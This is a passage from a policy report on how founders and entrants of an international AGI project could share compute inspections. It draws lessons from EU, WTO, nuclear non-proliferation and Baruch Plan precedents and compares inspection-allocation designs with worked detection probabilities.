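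To isolate the effect of fairness, Dellmuth and colleagues ran a survey experiment in late 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some people read one short positive statement about an international organisation, for example that it held its meetings in public, while others read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The researchers repeated this for the United Nations' work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

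| Quality in the statement | Procedure or results | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens democracy within countries | Results | 0.528 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Makes decisions openly | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Distributes benefits equally | Results | 0.383 |
| Solves problems effectively | Results | 0.368 |
| Gives members an equal say | Procedure | 0.256 |

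All six effects were statistically significant. On average, the statements about results raised confidence by 0.43 points and the statements about procedure by 0.38, so neither kind clearly mattered more. Equal say had the smallest effect, about half the size of the largest. Its effect was not significant in any of the three areas separately, although the smaller samples made an effect harder to detect.

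This suggests that founders could lose some public confidence by treating members unequally, and regain it through openness or good results. But the survey was about an equal say in decisions, and people might feel differently about being inspected by a state that refuses inspection itself. It also measured citizens' opinions, while governments would decide whether to join a project or cooperate with its inspectors. The researchers deliberately used positive statements, which usually have less effect than negative ones, so news that a founder had turned inspectors away might reduce confidence more than a promise of equality would raise it.

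Good results would also be harder to see in an AGI project. People can tell whether a financial crisis has ended without knowing how the IMF votes, but they can't tell whether a founder is secretly building something dangerous unless someone checks. For this part of the project's work, much of the evidence of good performance would come from a fair procedure.

### Bulgaria and Romania in the European Union

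The European Union (EU) subjected Bulgaria and Romania to monitoring that no other member faced, not even Croatia, which joined after them in 2013. In 2006 the European Commission, the EU's executive, still had serious doubts about both countries' courts and anti-corruption efforts, and about organised crime in Bulgaria. It created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) instead of delaying their entry. According to euinside's *The End of the CVM*, this let both countries join on the planned date, 1 January 2007, without meeting all the criteria. The Commission set six benchmarks for Bulgaria and four for Romania, and usually reported on each country once or twice a year.

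Politicians in both countries objected. *On different tracks* (Gateva, 2016) describes repeated complaints about double standards. According to Eurac Research, political parties argued that other members faced no check on the rule of law.

The mechanism also had very weak penalties. The Commission could use safeguard clauses in the accession treaty, but only for the first three years. The only concrete measure it mentioned was letting other members refuse to recognise Bulgarian or Romanian court decisions, and it never specifically threatened to do this. The two governments had a grievance and little to fear from ignoring the reports, so this case is a useful test of whether resentment reduces compliance.

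Sedelmeier and Lacatus (2019), in *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference?*, identified 600 assessments in the Commission's reports from 2007 to 2015 of how well Romania and Bulgaria had followed its anti-corruption recommendations. They scored each from 0 (no progress) to 3 (very good progress or full compliance). Romania did consistently better than Bulgaria and reached high scores by 2015. Bulgaria improved a little, then slipped back in 2014 and 2015. Sedelmeier (2020), the published version, kept the main conclusion that monitoring can improve compliance even without material sanctions.

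Both countries faced the same unequal treatment, so it cannot explain why one complied much better than the other. Sedelmeier and Lacatus attribute Romania's record mostly to strong new institutions, especially an anti-corruption prosecution service and an agency that checked officials' assets. The mechanism helped protect these institutions. In 2010 Romania's Constitutional Court struck down many of the asset agency's activities, and parliament tried to limit its powers. After a highly critical Commission report that July, parliament restored the agency's powers in a weaker form.

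These scores have a weakness, since the Commission was grading a programme it ran itself. Sedelmeier and Lacatus reply that a general tendency to see progress would raise both countries' scores and still leave Romania ahead. Compliance did not clearly reduce corruption. By the World Bank's measure of corruption control, both countries averaged 97% of their 2007 level in the following years, while eight other post-communist members averaged 99% of their level when they joined. *Mecanismo de cooperación y verificación para Rumanía y Bulgaria* (Medina Bernabé, 2024) notes that both countries' Democracy Index scores fell between 2006 and 2022, Romania's from 7.06 to 6.45 and Bulgaria's from 7.10 to 6.45. Nobody knows how either country would have done without the monitoring.

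### Who resented the monitoring?

The public liked the mechanism much more than the politicians did. In Eurobarometer's *The Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria and Romania* (2015), 79% of people in each country wanted the EU to have a role in tackling these problems. Sedelmeier and Lacatus report from the same survey that 78% of Bulgarians and 73% of Romanians wanted the mechanism to continue. Only 56% of Romanians and 44% of Bulgarians knew about it beforehand, so many were judging something they had just heard of. But support lasted in Bulgaria, where 72% still wanted to keep the mechanism ten years after the country joined the EU and only 8% wanted to end it at once, according to BTA's *Eurobarometer*.

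This is probably because the monitoring restrained politicians whom many voters thought corrupt. An AGI project probably could not count on similar support. Inspectors counting chips in an entrant's data centres would mainly reassure other countries, and the entrant's own citizens might see little benefit. Some might welcome foreign inspectors if they distrusted their government's use of AI, but that would depend on what the inspectors looked for and published.

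Even in Romania, campaigners who supported the mechanism saw its one-sidedness as a weakness. They told Sedelmeier and Lacatus they wanted the EU to extend it to other countries, so that politicians would find it harder to dismiss it as illegitimate.

Several other EU members, including Germany and the Netherlands according to Gateva, added to the resentment by imposing a penalty that was not in the rules. From 2010 they would let Bulgaria and Romania into the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks, only if the two countries made progress under the mechanism. The Commission objected because Schengen had its own conditions, which it thought both countries had met. People interviewed in Romania said that the link had not increased the mechanism's influence there, and that it might have strengthened opposition by giving the government an excuse to reject criticism.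 Founders of an AGI project could make the same mistake by withholding chips or model access from an entrant over a dispute for which the agreement did not set that penalty.

The monitoring lasted much longer than the threat of penalties. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision repealing Decision 2006/928/EC* (2023), Romania reversed some of its reforms between 2017 and 2019, and the Commission added eight recommendations to the twelve it had set for closing the mechanism. The Commission ended the mechanism in September 2023, after more than sixteen years. Bulgaria and Romania became full members of Schengen in January 2025.

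### How did the EU make its monitoring more equal?

Hungary and Poland joined the EU in 2004 without a comparable mechanism, and their governments later weakened the independence of their courts. Gateva wrote in 2016 that events in Poland had shown the limits of the EU's existing tools. A state's record at entry had proved a poor guide to its later behaviour, and the EU was monitoring the wrong countries, or at least too few.

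Since 2020 the European Commission has published an annual Rule of Law Report on every EU member, and since 2022 it has included recommendations for each. In 2024 it added Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia, which are applying to join. The Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) says the aim is to put these four on an "equal footing" with members. The report includes chapters on them, but their recommendations come in a separate annual review of applicants.

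The consequences remain unequal, because a poor assessment can keep an applicant out, but the EU has no procedure for expelling a member. However, the Commission can already use the report as evidence when it considers cutting a member's funds over breaches of the rule of law, and it has proposed a similar role for the report in the next long-term budget.

By the 2026 report, members had followed up 47% of the previous year's recommendations fully or in part, and had made at least limited progress on another 23%. These figures are not comparable with Romania's scores under the old mechanism, because the recommendations and the grading differ. But the new system shows that members can accept regular assessment of their own courts once everyone faces it. The reports do not reveal military or commercial secrets, though, so members give up much less by accepting them than they would by opening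 a data centre.

### China's special review at the World Trade Organization

China accepted a similar arrangement when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. Its accession terms created a Transitional Review Mechanism, under which the other members examined its compliance every year for eight years, with a final review in the tenth. No earlier member had faced anything like it. *Monitor With No Teeth* explains that members worried about whether China's central government could make local authorities follow WTO rules, and that no country of comparable importance in trade had joined with a system so far from WTO standards.

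The United States defended the review on the same grounds at the fifth annual meeting, in 2006. According to a WTO record, its representative said that earlier entrants had put their trade rules in order before joining, while China still had to issue, revise or repeal thousands of laws and other measures. China also had extra time to meet some of its commitments. Like Bulgaria and Romania, it therefore accepted a special review partly in exchange for early entry. Entering before meeting the normal standard is a better reason for an extra check than joining late, and it suggests that the check should end once the entrant meets that standard. This reason would not apply to a state that met every requirement of an AGI project on the day it joined.

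China considered the review discriminatory and did as little as it could. It sent officials to the meetings and gave information, but generally declined to answer questions in writing, arguing that its accession terms did not require written answers. The WTO bodies recorded what each side said and reached no findings on whether China was complying. The review ended in 2011 with few traceable results.

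The review's poor design contributed to this, along with China's resentment. The review could not order China to do anything, and the reviewing bodies worked by consensus, so China had a say in what they reported. The mechanism for Romania also had weak penalties, but the Commission could publish its own conclusions, and Romanian campaigners could use them at home. China had few independent groups that could have used such conclusions.

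China resisted the review, but it changed a great many laws to meet its other commitments. It has also complied with most of the WTO dispute rulings against it, although critics say it sometimes does so narrowly and that it never gave up state control of much of its economy. The dispute system applies to every member, and China has used it to win cases against the United States. This equal treatment may have helped persuade China to comply, but the threat of trade penalties also helped, and the evidence does not show which mattered more.

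The WTO also regularly reviewed every member's trade policy, and it reviewed larger traders more often. At the time, it reviewed the four largest every two years, the next sixteen every four years and most others every six. China went through this review too, on the same terms as the United States and the EU. An organisation can evidently give powerful members more scrutiny and still call its rules equal.

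Some of the resentment outlasted the special review. China's accession terms also let other members treat it as a non-market economy when they set duties on unfairly cheap imports. China believed this right expired in December 2016. The United States and the EU disagreed, and China brought complaints against both. An AGI project that gave entrants unequal terms for a limited time could face a similar dispute if it did not state precisely when and how those terms would end.

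### Do states still cooperate with the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted far longer than either of these mechanisms. It is also much more unequal, since only five members may have nuclear weapons, yet about 190 states belong to it. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) notes that its supporters like to point out that it has more signatories than any other arms control agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but most members have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons.

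Many states without nuclear weapons still resent the arrangement. In Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and many other members think they have not. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. The states that did join stayed in the older treaty and continued to accept its inspections.

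Resentment has had more effect when the IAEA has asked for new inspection powers. In 1997, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives them more information and access to more places. States can choose whether to accept it. More than 140 have brought it into force, but Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear-armed states made progress on disarmament, and Egypt objects to accepting more inspections while Israel remains outside the treaty.

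These governments may also have other motives. Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and it has tried to keep inspectors from seeing the design of its enrichment equipment. It might have refused the protocol even if the United States and Russia had disarmed faster. But inequality gives Brazil a respectable reason to refuse and makes it harder for nuclear-armed states to push Brazil to accept.

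Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, reviews the arguments about whether disarmament by nuclear-armed states makes others more cooperative. Some scholars think it has no effect because states worry about their neighbours, not about American or Russian policy. Knopf replies that the neighbour may be one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Indian leaders, for instance, have cited China's weapons as a reason for their own. Others think disarmament could encourage the spread of weapons, because allies that lost confidence in American protection might build their own. Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for the treaty but not solve all its problems.

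*Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Knopf's International Security summary of the review, identifies fairness as the strongest reason to expect such a link. Non-nuclear states complain that they are being asked to accept new duties, including the Additional Protocol, while the nuclear-armed states have not kept their side of the original bargain. Psychological research shows that people can react strongly to unfair treatment, and Knopf thinks this could lead some states to withhold cooperation even when the spread of nuclear weapons would harm them. He expects the effect to be modest. He bases his conclusion on a comparison of arguments and does not measure how much cooperation any particular step produced.

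New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”* is more sceptical. It accepts that American disarmament policy may have improved the atmosphere at treaty meetings, but finds no government that changed its position or behaviour as a result. That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects quick rewards for reciprocity, but it does not refute Knopf, who argues that non-nuclear states pay less attention to the number of warheads than to whether the nuclear-armed states intend to keep them indefinitely. By that standard, governments may have seen little change to reward.

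The anger over unequal checks is partly about a broken promise. If the founders of an AGI project told entrants openly that some military data centres would stay closed, entrants could weigh that before joining. If the founders promised to open those sites within five years and then kept finding reasons to delay, they would probably cause more resentment than if they had promised nothing.

### Why would resentment matter more in an AI agreement?

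In all three cases, states that resented unequal treatment mostly kept the main obligations they had accepted, but some gave the least cooperation the rules allowed or refused to accept more. This problem is tolerable for the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year and the IAEA has rarely had to ask members for major new powers.

An AI agreement would need new commitments from its members much more often. At the rate of algorithmic progress described earlier, a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train when the agreement began would take 10²⁵ two years later. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, declaring smaller sites and installing new equipment as it became available. A country that kept its original promises but refused to go further could leave a serious gap in the system within a few years.

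Founders could try to avoid this by keeping for themselves the power to change the rules, as the United States and China would under MIRI's draft. But they would still need other governments to find newly covered data centres, make their owners register the chips, and let inspectors in. A resentful government could do all of this slowly without openly breaking the agreement.

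## What arrangements lie between full reciprocity and none?

Founders could accept some checks without opening every data centre to inspection. Five designs lie between full reciprocity and a complete exemption, and a project could combine several. The ratings below are rough estimates for a project whose founders hold most of the chips.

| Design | Entrants' acceptance | Founders' security | Legitimacy | Chance of catching a founder |
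|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties set by compute | High | Weak without managed access | High | Best of the five |
| Founders open chosen sites | Low among states that can refuse | Strong | Low | Poor |
| Same declaration, different inspections | Fairly high | Good once the methods work | High if the standard is equal | Moderate for now |
| Inspectorate that reports only a verdict | Depends on who runs it | Good | Fairly high | Depends on its access |
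| One-sided checks that later become mutual | Depends on trust | Strong until the change | Falls if the date slips | None until the change |

### Duties set by compute

An agreement of this kind would base each member's obligations on its computing power, without mentioning founders or entrants. For example, any member with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to register them. A member with more than 100,000 would also have to report its large training runs each month and accept random inspections in proportion to the number of chips it has.

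The drafters would have to decide which countries are responsible for each chip. If only the host country were, an American company could shift inspection duties from the United States to an entrant by moving chips there. Counting each chip for both the host and the owner's home country would prevent this. A member that held a copy of the model weights would also need separate security duties, however few chips it had.

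The thresholds should reflect what inspectors can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a hidden facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents as detectable, but that number rests on a single analysis. Nobody has established how much smaller a facility could be and still be found.

Entrants would probably like this design because it makes the biggest holders accept the most checks, and a smaller founder might side with them for the same reason. The United States would resist it most, since most of the inspections would take place there. Gulf states that import many chips might accept the design at first and object once their own data centres crossed the higher threshold.

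### How should a project divide 60 inspections a year?

Suppose the invented coalition can carry out 60 inspections a year. Founder A has 10 million chips at 200 sites, Founder B has one million at 30, and Entrant C has 200,000 at 10. The table assumes that each member is breaking the rules at two sites, and that inspectors choose sites at random and recognise any violation at the sites they visit. The last column also assumes that each member's sites are all the same size.

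| Rule | Visits to A, B and C | Chance of a find in A | In B | In C | Coalition's chips at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect only entrants | 0, 0, 60 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Equal shares | 20, 20, 20 | 19% | 90% | 100% | 17% |
| Shares by compute | 54, 5, 1 | 47% | 31% | 20% | 26% |
| Five each, the rest by compute | 45, 9, 6 | 40% | 52% | 87% | 24% |

If all 60 inspections go to C, inspectors visit each of its sites six times and never enter A or B. Dividing the inspections equally looks fair but leaves 180 of A's sites without a visit.

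Dividing visits by compute gives the best chance of catching A. But C gets only one visit a year, and afterwards it knows that nobody will return until the next year. That would be dangerous if C held model weights or was passing chips to an outsider.

Giving each member at least five inspections fixes most of this problem. It lowers the chance of catching A by seven percentage points and raises the chance of catching C from 20% to 87%. C could still complain that it is more than twice as likely as A to be caught. If fairness means that any member that cheats faces the same risk of being caught, giving A, B and C 49, 8 and 3 inspections comes closer, with chances of 43%, 47% and 53%. With 71 inspections instead of 60, the project could have at least an even chance of catching any member that cheats.

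Researchers have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor arms agreements. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes a 2004 model by Avenhaus and Kilgour in which an inspector divides a fixed budget between two parties. It also notes that inspection games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side does best by acting partly at random. The project could therefore decide who receives each of the 60 visits by lottery, using the shares only to set the odds, so that C would never know it had received its last visit of the year.

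Timing would still favour A under every split. Even if inspectors made 54 visits spread evenly over a year, they would have only about a 9% chance of reaching one of A's two sites during a 59-day training run.

### Could founders choose which sites to open?

The nuclear-armed states' voluntary offers let them choose which civilian sites to open. A joint AGI project could use a stricter version:

- Each founder declares the number of chips at every site, including closed ones.
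- It opens sites that hold at least 80% of its chips.
- It gives a reason for each closed site and has to renew the exemption every year.
- The inspectorate has money for a minimum number of visits to open sites.
- A founder cannot close a site after inspectors have announced a visit.

This would protect the most sensitive sites, but a founder that wanted to cheat would do so at one of them. If A closed sites with 20% of its chips, the two million chips there could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 15 days. If it closed sites with only 1%, the run would take about 10 months. Counting the chips that enter and leave a closed site would not prevent such a run.

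The founders' armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably welcome the exemption and resist the 80% rule. States with good alternatives, China above all, would have little reason to accept a list their rival had chosen. Smaller states might accept it if they mainly wanted access to the project's models. The offer would be easier to defend if entrants could exempt some of their own sites on the same terms, though that would leave more chips unchecked.

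### The same declaration, different inspections

Every member could make the same declaration but choose how inspectors test it. One member might let them read its computer logs, while another might install sensors and re-run samples of its work. An annex would list the approved methods for each claim.

Baker and colleagues give some reason to think a founder could refuse one kind of access without escaping verification. They describe six largely independent kinds of verification: security features in chips, devices on network cables, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

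The difficulty is making sure the methods are equally strong. The agreement could set a standard based on a number of chips rather than a percentage, such as a 90% chance of finding 10,000 missing H100-equivalents within a year. A founder whose preferred method had not met the standard in independent tests would have to accept the default, which for now would rely on human inspectors.

The standard would also have to be realistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice visits with hardware checks, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed the scale say no one can yet carry out audits at the highest levels.

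Founders would gain most from this design because they could pay for the equipment that best protects their secrets. A poorer entrant might have to admit human inspectors because it could not afford sensors. The project could pay for everyone's equipment, but entrants would still worry that the founders had chosen methods they knew how to defeat. Cloud companies might also object, since a faulty device could interrupt their customers' work.

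### An inspectorate that reports only a verdict

An independent inspectorate could examine every member and tell the others only whether that member had complied. It would also need to be able to report "could not determine", so that it did not have to clear a state that had refused access. Its staff would be its own employees, not on loan from governments, and no member would receive the evidence.

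*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a related arrangement, in which an international body certifies compliance through devices on the chips and carries out audits only when someone disputes the result. Fewer people would visit data centres, but the devices would have to work, and the body would need a rule for when a complaint justified an audit.

Adding members would not spread the founders' secrets further, because a new member would see only the inspectorate's verdicts. But the inspectorate would collect secrets from every country, so it would be an obvious target for spies.

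A verdict is also only as reliable as the inspection behind it. Suppose an entrant thinks there is a 10% chance that A is cheating, and the inspectorate never accuses an innocent state. If the inspectorate catches 90% of violations, a clean verdict lowers the entrant's estimate to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, the estimate falls only to about 8%. The inspectorate should therefore publish how many sites it visited, which methods it used, and how often it found violations planted by a test team.

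The founders' intelligence agencies might resist most strongly, because they would lose the direct access to evidence that MIRI's draft would give them. Entrants might trust the inspectorate more if they helped choose its director and supplied some of its staff.

If a state were found to be cheating, the other members would have to punish it without seeing the evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but does not specify what response should follow. A small panel of judges from both founders and entrants could review the evidence in a secure room, but the accused state might still reject their decision.

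### One-sided checks that later become mutual

Founders could ask entrants to accept checks when they join, and could promise to accept the same checks themselves later. The founders' duty might begin on a set date, such as 1 January 2030, or at a technical milestone. The milestone could be that a system that re-runs samples of work has caught 95% of planted violations on 1,000 chips without leaking any planted secrets.

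Baker and colleagues list several unfinished tasks that could become milestones, including network devices, tamper-proof cases for servers, and small computing clusters that both sides can guard. But the founders would probably control much of this research, and they could postpone their own inspections by doing it slowly. Each milestone therefore needs a deadline, after which the founders must accept inspection by whatever methods are ready.

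Nuclear arms control offers some support for starting with weaker checks. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. But they took those steps together. Here the entrants would go first, and inspections could not catch a founder until the founders' own duties began.

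### The Baruch Plan

Governments argued over who should go first in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest.

In Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States promised to stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an "adequate system for control" was in "effective operation". The charter was supposed to set out the plan's stages, or at least how to move from one to the next. The United States would share more information and give up more control as the plan advanced. But the speech set no dates and did not specify who would decide whether the system was adequate.

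The American government had accepted that it would have to disclose some things early. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the basis for Baruch's plan, provided for disclosure in stages, starting with what other countries needed to judge whether the proposals could work.

The Soviet Union would still have had to reveal more at the beginning. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the plan started with a survey of Soviet resources that the United States did not have to reciprocate at that point. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan with little loss. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research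 and of its uranium and thorium, and was expected to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, thought this obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection" (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

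Gromyko told the UN Security Council in February 1947 that the American plan was one-sided and postponed the ban on atomic weapons "for an indefinite period" (*Hundred and sixth meeting*, 1947). He argued that a full control system would inevitably take time to work out, that the United States was still making bombs, and that some people were using those bombs to apply political pressure.

Both governments had reasonable fears. If inspections failed after the United States had destroyed its bombs, it would have lost its main advantage over a much larger Soviet army. If the United States kept its bombs after the Soviet Union had revealed its uranium deposits, the Soviet Union could not make that information secret again.

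The Soviet position moved a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's archive in which he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. In January 1952 the Soviet Union suggested that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, but by then both it and the United States had the bomb.

The UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. The US arsenal grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

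A better order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think several problems were each enough to make it fail, including distrust and weak support in both governments. Stalin had already launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Still, the dispute shows why "once adequate verification exists" would be a poor condition for opening the AGI founders' data centres if they alone decided what was adequate.

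### Who goes first in MIRI's draft?

Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their agreement, which they present as one possible path and not a recommendation. It has six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, start tracking chips and declare limited data.
2. They tell each other once a year, in confidence, what their most consequential AI systems do, which hardware these use and where the data centres are. They also give notice of major training runs, and other countries begin voluntary disclosures.
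3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways to verify what chips are doing.
4. The formal agreement takes effect.
5. Its members work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They build it if they have solved those problems.

This order is much better for entrants than Baruch's was for the Soviet Union, because the two founders disclose information to each other before anyone else has binding duties. But these early disclosures are confidential, so other countries would know that they had happened without knowing what they showed.

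Once the agreement is in force, monitoring would start with the largest clusters. Authorities would aim to monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters the agreement covers could wait until the second year. This order is mainly for safety, because large clusters can break the training limits fastest. It also means that a joining state with only a few university clusters would not have to accept monitoring before the United States or China.

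Taking small steps limits the harm from a broken promise. If a founder and an entrant each have ten sensitive sites, they could each open one a month. If the entrant goes first each month and the founder stops, the entrant has exposed only one more site than the founder. If the entrant has to open all ten first, it could lose ten times as much. The method fails if one step is worth more than everything after it, as the step that completes AGI might be.

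### Why might entrants doubt a promise of later inspections?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. A commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. A signed promise of future inspections may be neither binding in this sense nor credible.

The founders need money, chips and political support when the project begins. Suppose that by breaking their promise to accept inspections at that point, they would lose 10 and protect secrets worth 4. Three years later they may have AGI and need their partners less, so they would lose only 3 by breaking the promise, and their secrets would be worth 8. Founders could therefore sign sincerely and still refuse inspections later. An election could also bring in a government that never supported the promise.

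*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the similar problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against them. It discusses costly signals, which convey information or change incentives by imposing costs, and "foreclosure guarantees", which make a promise difficult or impossible to break. A founder could send a costly signal by opening a few valuable data centres before any entrant joined. A foreclosure guarantee would be harder to arrange, because founders would still control access to their data centres.

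An **automatic trigger** would start the founders' duties on the agreed date unless most founders and most entrants voted separately to postpone them. The founders would pass the necessary laws before the first entrant joined, so a later legislature could not block inspections by doing nothing. A legislature could still repeal those laws, and a founder could still refuse to admit inspectors. But the founder would have to break the agreement openly instead of claiming that its duties had not yet begun.

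**Benefits withheld from founders.** A founder could receive some of its votes or profits only after inspectors had visited its data centres. Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes. If three percentage points went to other members until the inspections took place, the United States would hold 49% and temporarily lose its majority. It would probably resist this strongly. Votes and profits might also matter less to a government that already had AGI.

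Withholding chips could matter for longer. Scher and colleagues mention making withdrawal harder with new chips that have hardware locks and would stop working unless several parties kept approving them. They also suggest putting important infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it. The same measures could penalise a founder that refused inspectors. But a founder is unlikely to let other governments switch off its hospitals' or armed forces' computers, and a hacker might learn to trigger the locks. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties' approval whenever a verification device can also enforce the rules.

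Under a **right to suspend**, entrants could stop admitting inspectors if the founders missed their date. Entrants could write this right into their own laws, but suspension would not recover anything they had already disclosed. A single entrant would also have little leverage, because if C stopped inspections, A would lose sight of less than 2% of the coalition's chips. Twenty entrants like C would have 4 million chips between them, so a joint suspension would matter more, but it would also leave the entrants unable to check each other.

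Entrants could reduce their risk by sealing their declarations. Each would encrypt its chip register and publish a hash of it when it joined, and the founders would do the same. All would release their keys on the same day. Nobody could alter a register in the meantime, and an entrant would reveal nothing if the founders backed out. This works for registers but not for visits, and nobody could check whether the registers were accurate until the release date.

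The timing of the founders' inspections probably matters more than any of these devices. If the agreement barred the project's largest training run until inspectors had visited the founders' data centres, the founders would have to comply while they still needed something from their partners. They might object that the delay would give a rival outside the project more time, but they could avoid the delay by admitting the inspectors early.
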